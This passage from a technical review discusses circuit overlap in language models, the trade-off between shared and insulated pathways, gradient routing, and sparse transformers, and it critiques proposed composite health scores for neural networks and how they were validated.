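Studies that damage language models have found that different lesions cause different symptoms, but they have not found clean double dissociations. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that damage to feed-forward layers tends to produce vague, short or formulaic text that drifts from the prompt, while damage to attention produces different symptoms. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes lesions that isolate circuits for particular language functions, but finds that the resulting impairments are highly entangled.

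A circuit is a small set of components, or of connections between them, that is responsible for a behaviour. Researchers often compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts they share divided by the number of parts in at least one of them. Csordás and colleagues computed the same ratio for weights. The overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the circuits. It is about 0.05 for two random sets that each contain 10% of a model's parts, and about 0.01 for sets of 2.5%. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) therefore compares its circuits with randomly sampled connections.

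Interpreting an overlap score also requires knowing how much circuits for the same task overlap. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task, with each circuit containing the top 5% of connections. So an overlap of 0.4 between the circuits for two different tasks would be weak evidence that the model handles the two tasks separately.

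In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured circuit overlap and ran ablations on six tasks and five models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of model parts with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half the examples. They measured specificity by how much more performance on a task fell when they ablated its own circuit than when they ablated another task's.

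As with rotated axes, whether circuits look separate depends on the choice of parts. When the parts were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, and removing a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When the parts were individual neurons, most pairs of tasks had almost no overlap, and the difference in accuracy loss was 29.4 points. But the neuron circuit shared across a task's examples typically covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for any one example, compared with 89% for the larger components.

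High overlap between the circuits for two tasks doesn't show that the model uses the same method for both. An earlier study of GPT-2 Medium found that two tasks shared 78% of their attention heads and interpreted this as reuse of an algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that some components may be necessary for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward blocks. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the start of the text.

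The choice of ablation method had little effect on these results. Li and Subramani compared setting components to zero with replacing them by their average activation. For heads and blocks, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97, and the specificity gap rose only from 0.7 to 1.6 points. For neurons, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.86, depending on how they found the circuits. This agreement doesn't rule out self-repair, which could hide a component's role under either method.

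The method used to find the circuit mattered much more. A second attribution method, which changes how gradients pass backwards through the model, gave a specificity gap of 5.4 points for heads and blocks. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, less than half the overlap between different tasks under the first method. An overlap figure from a single attribution method may therefore depend as much on the method as on the model.

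Kisako and colleagues tested ten tasks on five models and concluded that the circuits were more modular. While a model performed one task, they kept only the connections in another task's circuit intact and replaced the activations passing through the rest with those from an altered prompt. Circuits for arithmetic written in digits and in words worked fairly well for each other's tasks, but arithmetic circuits worked poorly for grammar. Circuits did not transfer even between two similar tasks, finding which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first and finding the main word of a phrase. The separation persisted when they changed the size of the circuits.

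These findings are compatible with Li and Subramani's because the two experiments test different things. Suppose arithmetic and grammar both need the same feed-forward blocks, but each also needs a few attention heads of its own. The arithmetic circuit alone could not handle grammar because it would lack grammar's heads, but damage to the shared blocks would harm both abilities. Kisako and colleagues warn that circuits with little overlap may still depend on a few important shared connections.

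A stricter test is to remove only the components exclusive to one task and check whether the model can still do the others. When Li and Subramani did this with heads and blocks, only addition came close to passing. Removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on their own, or more.

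## Is a network with more insulated pathways a better one?

Insulation helps a network that has to perform several tasks at once, but it can slow learning when the tasks are related. If two tasks use the same representation, training on either can improve it for both, but the tasks interfere when the network performs them together. Separate representations avoid this interference but take longer to learn. Researchers have measured this trade-off in small networks, and others have tried to build separation into larger networks to make them easier to interpret or to make unwanted knowledge removable.

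### Sharing and interference

*Geometry of Shared Representations* (Henselman-Petrusek, Segert and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that is given a coloured word and can respond by speaking or pointing. This gives four tasks: naming the colour, reading the word aloud, pointing according to the colour and pointing according to the word. The network needs the fewest representations if it has one of the colour and one of the word, and uses each for both kinds of response. But if it has to name the colour and point according to the word at the same time, both representations and both outputs are active, so the word also affects the spoken response and the colour affects where the network points. Separate copies of each representation for speaking and pointing would prevent this, but the network would have to learn each copy.

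Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017) tested the trade-off in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, using networks with 100 hidden units and nine tasks. Each task required the network to use five input values to choose one of five output units, and an extra input specified the task. The tasks used three groups of outputs. The researchers varied how many input values tasks from different groups shared, from none to all five, and trained 100 networks on each of the six versions. They then switched on two tasks at once. The more input values the tasks shared, the more similar the networks' weights for those tasks became, and the worse the networks did two tasks together.

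A second experiment kept the tasks the same and varied how similar the starting weights were for tasks with the same inputs. When the tasks overlapped completely, more similar starting weights made learning faster and multitasking worse. The effects were modest, with average training times between about 70 and 85 iterations and average multitasking accuracy between about 42% and 52%. When the tasks had less in common, similar starting weights sped up learning less but still harmed multitasking.

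For a simplified linear network with M kinds of input and M kinds of output, Musslick and colleagues derive the rule

t² ∝ Q/M,

where t is the number of iterations needed to learn all the tasks and Q is the largest number of tasks the network can do at once. With 16 kinds of input and output, full sharing makes learning four times as fast as learning one task by itself, but the network can do only one task at a time. Dividing the outputs into four groups, each with its own hidden units, allows four tasks at once and doubles the training time.

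Even a large network often can't perform many tasks at once if some of them share representations. Petri and Musslick (2021) explain why in *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures*. Two tasks conflict if they share an input or an output, or if a third task links the input of one to the output of the other, as pointing according to the colour does in the example above. The size of the largest set of tasks without a conflict is the limit on how many the network can perform at once. In 400 networks trained to share representations as much as possible, accuracy dropped as soon as the number of simultaneous tasks exceeded this limit.

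The limit applies to the best possible choice of tasks. A typical choice does much worse because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of tasks. If any two tasks have a 10% chance of conflicting, five tasks (ten pairs) can all run together about 35% of the time, and ten tasks (45 pairs) less than 1% of the time.

*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) reports the same trade-off in a deep convolutional network for a simulated drone at sea. The network had to name an object, such as a whale or a boat, or give a location, using either a camera image or a GPS position. The more hidden units the tasks shared, the faster the network learned and the more errors it made when doing two tasks at once. Some errors remained even when the tasks shared no hidden units, so shared units can't explain all the interference.

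Which network is better depends on the penalty for doing tasks one after another. Ravi and colleagues divide the reward for doing so by 1 + c, where c represents this penalty. Suppose a network with shared representations is right 90% of the time on single tasks, while one with separate representations is right 60% of the time on two at once. The first network gets more reward only when c is below 0.5. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) likewise treats the right balance as dependent on the demands of the tasks. Developers can also run several copies of a network with shared representations, but Ravi and colleagues point out that this takes more memory and computation.

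### Specialisation without a purpose

Pathways can specialise even if the task doesn't require it. *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) analyses networks in which several chains of layers receive the same input and their outputs are summed. Because the layers are linear, the task breaks down into independent features, which correspond to the singular values of the correlations between inputs and correct outputs. The paper tracks how much each chain contributes to each feature.

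For one feature, the strength p of a chain's last layer grows at a rate proportional to

(p² + 1)^((D − 1)/2) × (S − T),

where D is the number of weight matrices in the chain, S is the strength the feature should reach and T is the strength that all the chains together have reached so far. The second factor is the same for every chain, so they all stop growing once the feature is complete. The first factor favours a chain that is already ahead, and this advantage increases with depth. If p is 1 in one chain and 0.5 in another, the first grows 1.3 times as fast when each chain has two weight matrices, and 4.1 times as fast when each has seven.

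Simulations matched this analysis. When two chains had two weight matrices each, they divided the features roughly equally. With seven matrices each, each of the strongest features ended up mostly in one chain. Small random differences in the starting weights determined which chain, and several features could end up in the same one. Small networks with ReLU or tanh units showed the same trend. Shi and colleagues also mention AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that its developers divided between two graphics processors. One half learned mainly about colour and the other mainly about texture.

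The chains in these simulations had the same inputs and the same loss, so their separation came from depth and chance. Shi and colleagues suggest that this separation might still help, for example by making features easier for later layers to learn from, but they did not test the idea.

### Choosing where a network learns

Normally, any training example can change any weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) limits which parts of a network learn from which data. For each example or token, the developer supplies a mask that blocks the gradient at chosen units. These units still help produce the output, but that example or token doesn't change the weights leading into them.

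Cloud and colleagues first trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. To measure the separation, they trained new decoders on one half at a time. A decoder trained on the half meant for 5 to 9 could reconstruct those digits but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This result varied little over 20 runs.

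The separation also required a penalty on the size of the 32 numbers. Without routing, a network trained on only five of the digits learns features that can also reconstruct the other five, so the method had to counteract the network's tendency to use the same features for different digits.

In language models, routing is mainly used to remove knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. They added extra units, routed selected tokens from these stories to them, and deleted the units after training. They then trained the model briefly on the other stories, which repaired some of the damage. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method was more effective at removing the model's ability to predict forest stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training. Cloud and colleagues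 attribute this to "absorption", in which the routed units also learn from related unlabelled data. However, the method also raised the model's loss on the other stories.

Cloud and colleagues' largest language model had 0.7 billion parameters, and they routed 20 tokens related to virology. After deletion and retraining, the loss on general text returned almost to its original level, while the loss on virology text remained about 0.1 higher. The model therefore typically gave the right token in virology text about 10% less probability, so the deletion was selective but left much of the knowledge in place. They also used routing in a simple grid game, with separate modules for reaching two kinds of square. By disabling one module, they could steer the program towards the other kind of square, even when only 1% of the training data had labels.

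*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduces a refined version called Selective Gradient Masking and compares it with two ways of filtering the training data. One removes only biology articles, and the other also removes articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. A good method should raise the loss on biology as much as possible and the loss on other subjects as little as possible. Judging by the size of the gradients, unlabelled examples of the unwanted subject mainly changed the parameters set aside for it, which supports the absorption explanation.

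### Removing most of the connections

Developers can also restrict the number of connections without deciding what each part should learn. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a comparable loss. Removing only a task's circuit severely impaired performance on that task.

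Comparing models with similar losses makes it unlikely that the circuits were small just because the sparse models were worse, but it doesn't show how much extra computation the sparse models needed to reach that loss. Small circuits also aren't necessarily separate, because two tasks could depend on the same one. Testing for separation would require a double dissociation.

The benefits for interpretation extend to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models such as Pythia-70M. It treats the sparse models as a testbed for methods that might later work on dense ones. The OpenAI researchers also trained "bridges", linear maps between the representations of a sparse model and those of an existing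 dense model.

### One pathway for each class

In *The Neural Division of Labor*, Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze (2026) gave every class its own pathway in image classifiers. All classes share the first layers, and the later layers are divided into "experts", one for each class, with no connections between them. The paper's Push-Pull loss is the logarithm of the total activity in the later layers minus the logarithm of the activity in the correct expert. The loss is 0.22 if the correct expert has 8 of 10 units of activity, and 0.92 if it has 4.

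The study compared isolated experts with two fully connected networks, one trained with the standard loss and the other with the Push-Pull loss. It then converted all the trained networks into spiking networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses.

| Network | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Operations per digit image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, standard loss | 98.2% | 82.8% | 2,560,000 |
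| Fully connected, Push-Pull loss | 98.2% | 83.3% | 492,000 |
| Isolated experts, Push-Pull loss | 98.2% | 82.7% | 37,000 |

Isolation hardly affected accuracy and greatly reduced the number of operations. That count excludes the shared layers, so the saving for the whole network is smaller. The isolated networks had 272,000 parameters against 459,000 for the fully connected ones on digits, and about 349,000 against 352,000 on CIFAR-10, although the abstract claims a reduction of an order of magnitude. In the largest test, with 100 classes of photographs, all three kinds of network had similar accuracy, but the researchers reported only the best of ten runs for each.

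Bazhenov and colleagues also claim that isolation protects networks from forgetting. They trained networks on some of the digits and then on the rest, with only noisy average images standing in for the first group during the second stage. Networks with isolated experts kept an accuracy of 80–90%, while fully connected networks with the standard loss fell to 20–30% on the first group.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of isolation, because the researchers froze the old experts' weights but let all the weights in the standard networks change. When they let the old experts keep learning in a test with nine old digits, accuracy on those digits fell to about 40%. Isolation made it easy to find the weights to freeze, but much of the protection came from freezing them. The benefit was also smaller when the networks learned one new digit at a time. In that test, the isolated networks' final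 accuracy was 54% according to the main text and about 40% according to a figure caption.

### Lost sharing and missing backups

Separate pathways may have to learn the same thing twice, as in Csordás and colleagues' networks that computed two sums. The duplication did no visible harm there, but the networks could hardly use what they learned from one sum to improve at the other. In two of Soligo and colleagues' grid tasks, performance had fallen somewhat by the time the modules separated completely.

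An isolated pathway also has no backup. In the isolated networks of Bazhenov and colleagues, each class's output receives signals only from its own expert, so nothing like the backup heads in GPT-2 small can take over if that expert fails. They argue that isolation makes a faulty expert easier to find and retrain, but they did not damage any experts to test this.

However, backups make it harder for a developer to delete dangerous knowledge, because the model may still be able to use that knowledge after the deletion. The same degree of insulation can therefore make knowledge easier to remove but the network less reliable.

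### Changes during training

An insulation score can't be used to judge a network without knowing what the network has to do. Separation can reflect independent tasks, but it can also reflect duplicated work or, as in Shi and colleagues' simulations, chance differences in the starting weights. It can even occur in networks that memorise random labels, as in Filan and colleagues' work.

A change in separation during training could be more informative if the developer knows which functions should be separate. Growing overlap between two tasks that must run at the same time would be a warning. For related tasks that run one at a time, growing separation might mean that learning one no longer helps the network improve at another.

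Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues came closest to testing the first of these ideas. They computed a network's average hidden activations for each of four tasks, in which it responds to a colour or a word by speaking or pointing. If the tasks fully share their representations, these four averages form a parallelogram, because switching from colour to word changes the activations in the same way for speaking and pointing. Their measure is based on how far the points move from this shape as the representations separate.

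The measure correlated with the network's multitasking error during training, at 0.99 for two simultaneous tasks and 0.97 for five. Two quantities that both change steadily will correlate even if they are unrelated, so the researchers also alternated between training on single tasks and training on several at once. This made the error rise and fall repeatedly, and the correlation was still 0.96. In a separate comparison, dimension estimates based on the spectrum distinguished networks trained on single tasks from networks trained to multitask, with an accuracy above 95%.

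The researchers used small networks and compared the measure with the error at the same moment. They did not test whether the measure changed before the error did, or how often it would raise a false alarm. A developer who can measure the multitasking error directly would benefit from tracking insulation only if it gave an earlier warning.

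## Can the measures be combined into one health score?

Every measure described so far misses some kinds of failure, so researchers have tried combining several, hoping to miss fewer. To produce a single score, they have to decide whether higher or lower values of each measure are better, put the measures on a common scale and weight them. Four recent studies describe a network's internal state with several measures, or with measures borrowed from brain research, and they handle these decisions differently.

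### A reasoning score without labels

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, propose a "reasoning health score" that requires no correct answers. They gave language models questions from a miscellaneous section of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and let them write responses of up to 15,000 tokens. At each token they recorded the last layer's representation, so every response became a path of points. The score is

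H = log(D_world) × V / exp(0.1 × D_stim).

Ma and colleagues estimate D_stim, the intrinsic dimension of the path, from each point's 20 nearest neighbours. V, the "information volume", grows as the path spreads further and in more directions. They treat D_world, the intrinsic dimension of the model's token embeddings, as the model's capacity to represent different concepts. On their account, a healthy model has a high D_world, a low D_stim and a high V.

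For example, if D_world is 1,000, V is 400 and D_stim is 8, the score is about 1,240. Raising D_stim to 10 lowers it to about 1,020. Raising V to 489 as well would bring it back to about 1,240.

Ma and colleagues computed the score for models from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and versions of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1), with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the score and published results was above 0.9 on every benchmark they examined. But larger models usually do better on benchmarks, so anything that increases with size would produce much of this correlation, and they report no correction for size. The formula for V also includes the layer's width, so a path that varies equally in 100 directions, with variance 1 in each, has a V of 347 in a layer of 1,024 units and 416 in a layer of 4,096.

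The study claims to separate sound inference (running a trained model) from "pathological" inference, but it includes no models or responses that anyone had independently identified as pathological. In practice, "pathological" means outside the region where the best-performing models cluster. The score's high correlation with benchmark results shows that it can rank these models, but doesn't show that it can detect a fault.

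One of the controls, shuffling the order of the points in each path, also can't work as intended, because neither the dimension estimate nor V depends on that order. Shuffling should have left both numbers unchanged, but Ma and colleagues report that neither this nor two other controls reproduced the stable, compact structure.

### A profile in which high rank is a bad sign

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, keep three numbers separate instead of merging them. They ran eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 100 general prompts, which they cut off at lengths from 20 to 150 tokens. The profile consists of:

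- the entropy floor, which is the lowest average uncertainty about the next token at any prompt length
- the highest covariance effective rank of the last layer at any length
- the highest participation ratio of the last layer at any length

In a combined score, each measure is divided by its largest possible value. For the two dimension measures this is usually the layer's width, so 50 dimensions count as 5% in a layer of 1,000 units and 1% in a layer of 5,000.

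Chakraborty and colleagues regard a very high effective rank as a sign of diffuse, over-expanded representations. This is the opposite of the view behind RankMe, although that view came from work on image models. Their evidence is thin. All nine correlations between the three measures and three benchmarks were negative, but only the one between entropy and a set of reasoning tasks was statistically significant (p = 0.03, uncorrected for the nine tests).

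The entropy floor tends to be lower in larger models. Its rank correlation with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat falsehoods, was −0.80 but shrank to −0.29 after the researchers controlled for model size. Compact representations were still strongly associated with success at continuing patterns of symbols after the same control, with partial correlations of −0.82 for effective rank and −0.90 for the participation ratio.

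However, Chakraborty and colleagues designed the symbol task with these measures in mind, and their scoring ignores symbol order. A model that continues "DYDY" with "YD" instead of "DY" therefore gets full marks. On a bracket-completion task they did not design, the correlation with effective rank was −0.69 before controlling for size and −0.55 after, and neither was significant.

The order of the models also depends on how they summarise each measure. When they took the lowest effective rank over the prompt lengths instead of the highest, the new order correlated at −0.31 with the old one. They suggest that a sudden rise in effective rank could warn of trouble in a model in use, but they didn't test this by following a model through a failure.

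### An index of activity over time

In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) adapted two measures from studies of brain activity. They recorded the activity of 128 units in GPT-2-medium, a model with 345 million parameters, while it generated 256 tokens at a time.

The Hurst exponent describes how long fluctuations in a unit's activity persist. A value of 0.5 means that they have no memory, and higher values mean that a rise tends to be followed by further rises. Ugail and Howard give the highest score to an exponent of 0.7, which is typical of the waking brain, and lower scores to values further away in either direction. The other measure, metastability, is the standard deviation over time of how closely the units' slow oscillations line up. The index is

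Ψ′ = 0.5 × H_z + 0.5 × M_z,

where H_z and M_z are the two scores, each expressed as the number of standard deviations from its average over all trials.

They ran 15 trials in each of five conditions.

| Condition | Average index |
|---|---|
| Reasoning prompts, intact model | 0.411 |
| Reasoning prompts, random noise added to some weights | 0.191 |
| Reasoning prompts, some attention heads removed | 0.167 |
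| Reasoning prompts, very random choice of tokens | −0.194 |
| Instructions to repeat a word or phrase | −0.575 |

The index separated ordinary reasoning from the very random output with an effect size of d = 1.82, meaning that the averages were 1.82 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reasoning trial would score higher than a randomly chosen noisy one about 90% of the time. But the comparisons with the two damaged models matter more for a health indicator. Their effect sizes were 0.60 and 0.58, so a reasoning trial would score higher only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and neither difference was significant. The difference between reasoning and repetition was also not significant after correction for multiple tests, although the standard errors published with the averages imply a much clearer difference (a t-value of about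 7.9 instead of the reported 2.48).

Ugail and Howard damaged layers 20 to 23 but recorded layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, so the recordings could not have shown the damage directly. Damage to a late layer can't change how earlier layers process the same text, so the index could respond only to differences in the text the damaged models generated. The model with missing heads scored higher than the intact one in the two earliest layers (0.444 against 0.196).

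Metastability may add little except noise. If 128 units oscillated with unrelated timing, their alignment would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.041. The averages for the five conditions were close to this chance level, between 0.039 and 0.041. A comparison with units whose timing has been made unrelated would show whether the measure detects any coordination.

The scale is also specific to this experiment. An index of zero is the average for these 75 trials, so adding a sixth condition would change every score. To score a single new run, a developer would first have to choose a fixed set of healthy runs for comparison.

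### A brain measure that reversed

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, tested whether the perturbational complexity index, another measure from brain research, keeps its meaning in artificial networks. To calculate the index, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse, record the electrical response at many points on the scalp, and compress the recording as a computer compresses a file. The response is more complex, and so harder to compress, when a person is awake than in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Researchers take a high value as a sign that many parts of the brain are interacting while still doing different things.

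Phua built small agents that move around a grid and have to remember cues. One kind had a workspace, a shared store of four slots with 16 numbers each, and cues had to pass through it before the agent could act on them. To compute the measure, Phua injected a pulse of noise, recorded the activity that followed, converted it to zeros and ones, and compressed it. Over 20 training runs of each kind, the agents with the workspace averaged 0.33, compared with 0.78 for recurrent agents without a workspace and 0.84 for agents with no memory. The agents with the workspace should have scored highest if tighter connections produce more complex responses.

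The most direct explanation is that a shared bottleneck makes activity repetitive. Suppose a recording covers four units, each either on or off, for eight time steps. If the units vary independently and at random, describing the recording takes 32 bits. If all four copy one shared signal, it takes only eight bits and an instruction to copy them. The copying units are more tightly connected, but their activity is easier to compress.

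Phua gives two further explanations. The workspace may pull activity back towards a few stable patterns after a pulse, and the other agents may have produced disorderly activity because they were failing. In the memory task, only the workspace received the cues, so agents without one could do little more than guess. Random activity is hard to compress, and the measure doesn't distinguish it from a rich, organised response.

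It is unclear whether the three kinds of agent in this comparison received equivalent disturbances, because the published method applies the pulse to the workspace, which two of them don't have. Phua treats the result as specific to these agents and this version of the measure, not as evidence against using the measure in people.

The reversal still shows that a measure's direction can't be assumed to carry over from brains to networks. In people, researchers could check the index against states identified in other ways, such as sleep and anaesthesia. For artificial networks, the index needs a separate calibration, using networks known to be working or failing. Ugail and Howard's target of 0.7 for the Hurst exponent, which they acknowledge is a rule of thumb, needs calibrating too. In their data, the average exponent was closer to 0.7 for the noisy output (0.691) than for reasoning (0.721).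 The noisy trials must have scored lower because they varied more around their average.

Phua also combined markers to predict how much worse agents would do on unfamiliar inputs. An index of how widely the workspace slots shared information explained about 15% of the variation. Adding the difference in complexity between correct and incorrect trials raised this to about 17%. Higher values went with worse performance on unfamiliar inputs, so a health score that counted these markers as good would have tended to rate the worse-performing agents as healthier.

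Part of this result reflects how the agents were built. Phua set the sharing index to zero for every agent without a workspace, so the index partly reflects whether an agent had one. A third marker, which measures how well an agent's confidence matches its accuracy, improved the prediction further but has the same problem, because it was at chance for every agent without a self-monitoring module.

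### When collapse looks like clarity

One measure can also improve because another gets worse. *Through the Looking Glass* describes eight small language models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. Five trained successfully. The other three were clearly worse at predicting held-out text, and the participation ratio of their early layers was 30 to 46, compared with 98 to 107 in the successful models.

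The failed models nevertheless did better on legibility, a measure of how well a unit's weights identify the inputs that activate it most strongly. They scored between 41 and 49, and the successful models between 34 and 38. This is probably because representations with fewer dimensions are easier to predict. If most inputs differ along only a few directions, many units will respond to the same inputs, and a guess that is right for one unit will often be right for others. The scores are not corrected for chance agreement, which could also rise when representations have fewer dimensions.

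Averaging the two measures would hide much of the damage. The failed model with the highest participation ratio had 44% of the successful models' average ratio but 137% of their average legibility. The mean of these percentages is 91%, which looks like a minor shortfall. The study found the problem because it sorted the models by prediction quality before computing any legibility scores. It therefore always reports the two measures together.

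### What an average hides

An average can also give the same score to networks with opposite faults. Suppose a developer rates networks from 0 to 100 on effective dimensionality and on the separation of their pathways, and healthy networks score between 45 and 55 on both. Network A has collapsed to a few dimensions but its pathways are well separated, so it scores 20 and 80. Network B uses many dimensions but its tasks interfere with each other, so it scores 80 and 20. Both average 50, as a healthy network might, so no threshold on the average can flag them without also flagging healthy networks.

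Changing the weights only changes which faults cancel out. If dimensionality counts for 70% of the score and separation for 30%, a fall of 15 points in dimensionality cancels a rise of 35 points in separation. Multiplying the ratings would give networks A and B a lower score than a healthy network, since 20 × 80 is 1,600 and 50 × 50 is 2,500. But a network with ratings of 25 and 100 would also score 2,500. Ma and colleagues' formula has the same weakness, because a larger volume can make up for a higher dimension.

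An average can also count the same property twice. Two of Chakraborty and colleagues' three numbers measure dimensionality, so a simple average of the three would give it two thirds of the weight.

A profile avoids these problems by keeping a separate normal range for each measure. It would flag both A and B, and show that A has too few dimensions and B too little separation. A score based on the largest departure from a normal range would also flag them, but wouldn't tell the developer what to repair. But each measure added to a profile creates another chance of a false alarm, as with the ten tests in Wang's monitor.

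### Testing a score on new networks

Signs, weights and thresholds all give researchers opportunities to fit a score to chance patterns. Suppose a researcher compares eight models on a measure unrelated to their accuracy. The correlation between the two will have an average size of about 0.3. If the researcher decides only afterwards whether high values are good or bad, the measure will always appear to work. Fitting weights makes this worse. With three unrelated measures and eight models, a score with the best-fitting weights will explain on average 3/7, or 43%, of the variation in those models' accuracy, but it will explain none of the variation in new models.

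Researchers therefore need one group of networks for choosing the measures, signs, weights and thresholds, and another for testing them unchanged. The test group should include healthy networks and networks with known faults. If the score is meant to work across architectures, the test group should also include architecture families that weren't used to design it. Running more prompts through the same eight models doesn't increase the number of networks tested. The healthy networks must also be new, because that monitor raised false alarms on held-out runs.

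| Study | Known faults in the test | What was fixed in advance | New networks for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | None | The penalty of 0.1, but not the rest of the formula | No |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | None | No weights needed, but no normal ranges set | No |
| Ugail and Howard | Two kinds of damage to one model | Equal weights, but the scale came from the test trials | No |
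| Phua | Removed parts and added noise | The expected direction of the complexity measure, but not the weights of the combined score | No |

None of the four met this standard. Ma and colleagues tested their formula on the same models they had used to develop it. Chakraborty and colleagues tested their measures on other researchers' tasks, which is a useful check, but used the same eight models. Phua came closest in one respect, by testing a prediction that could fail and reporting that it failed. None of the studies reports how often its measures would raise a false alarm on a healthy network.
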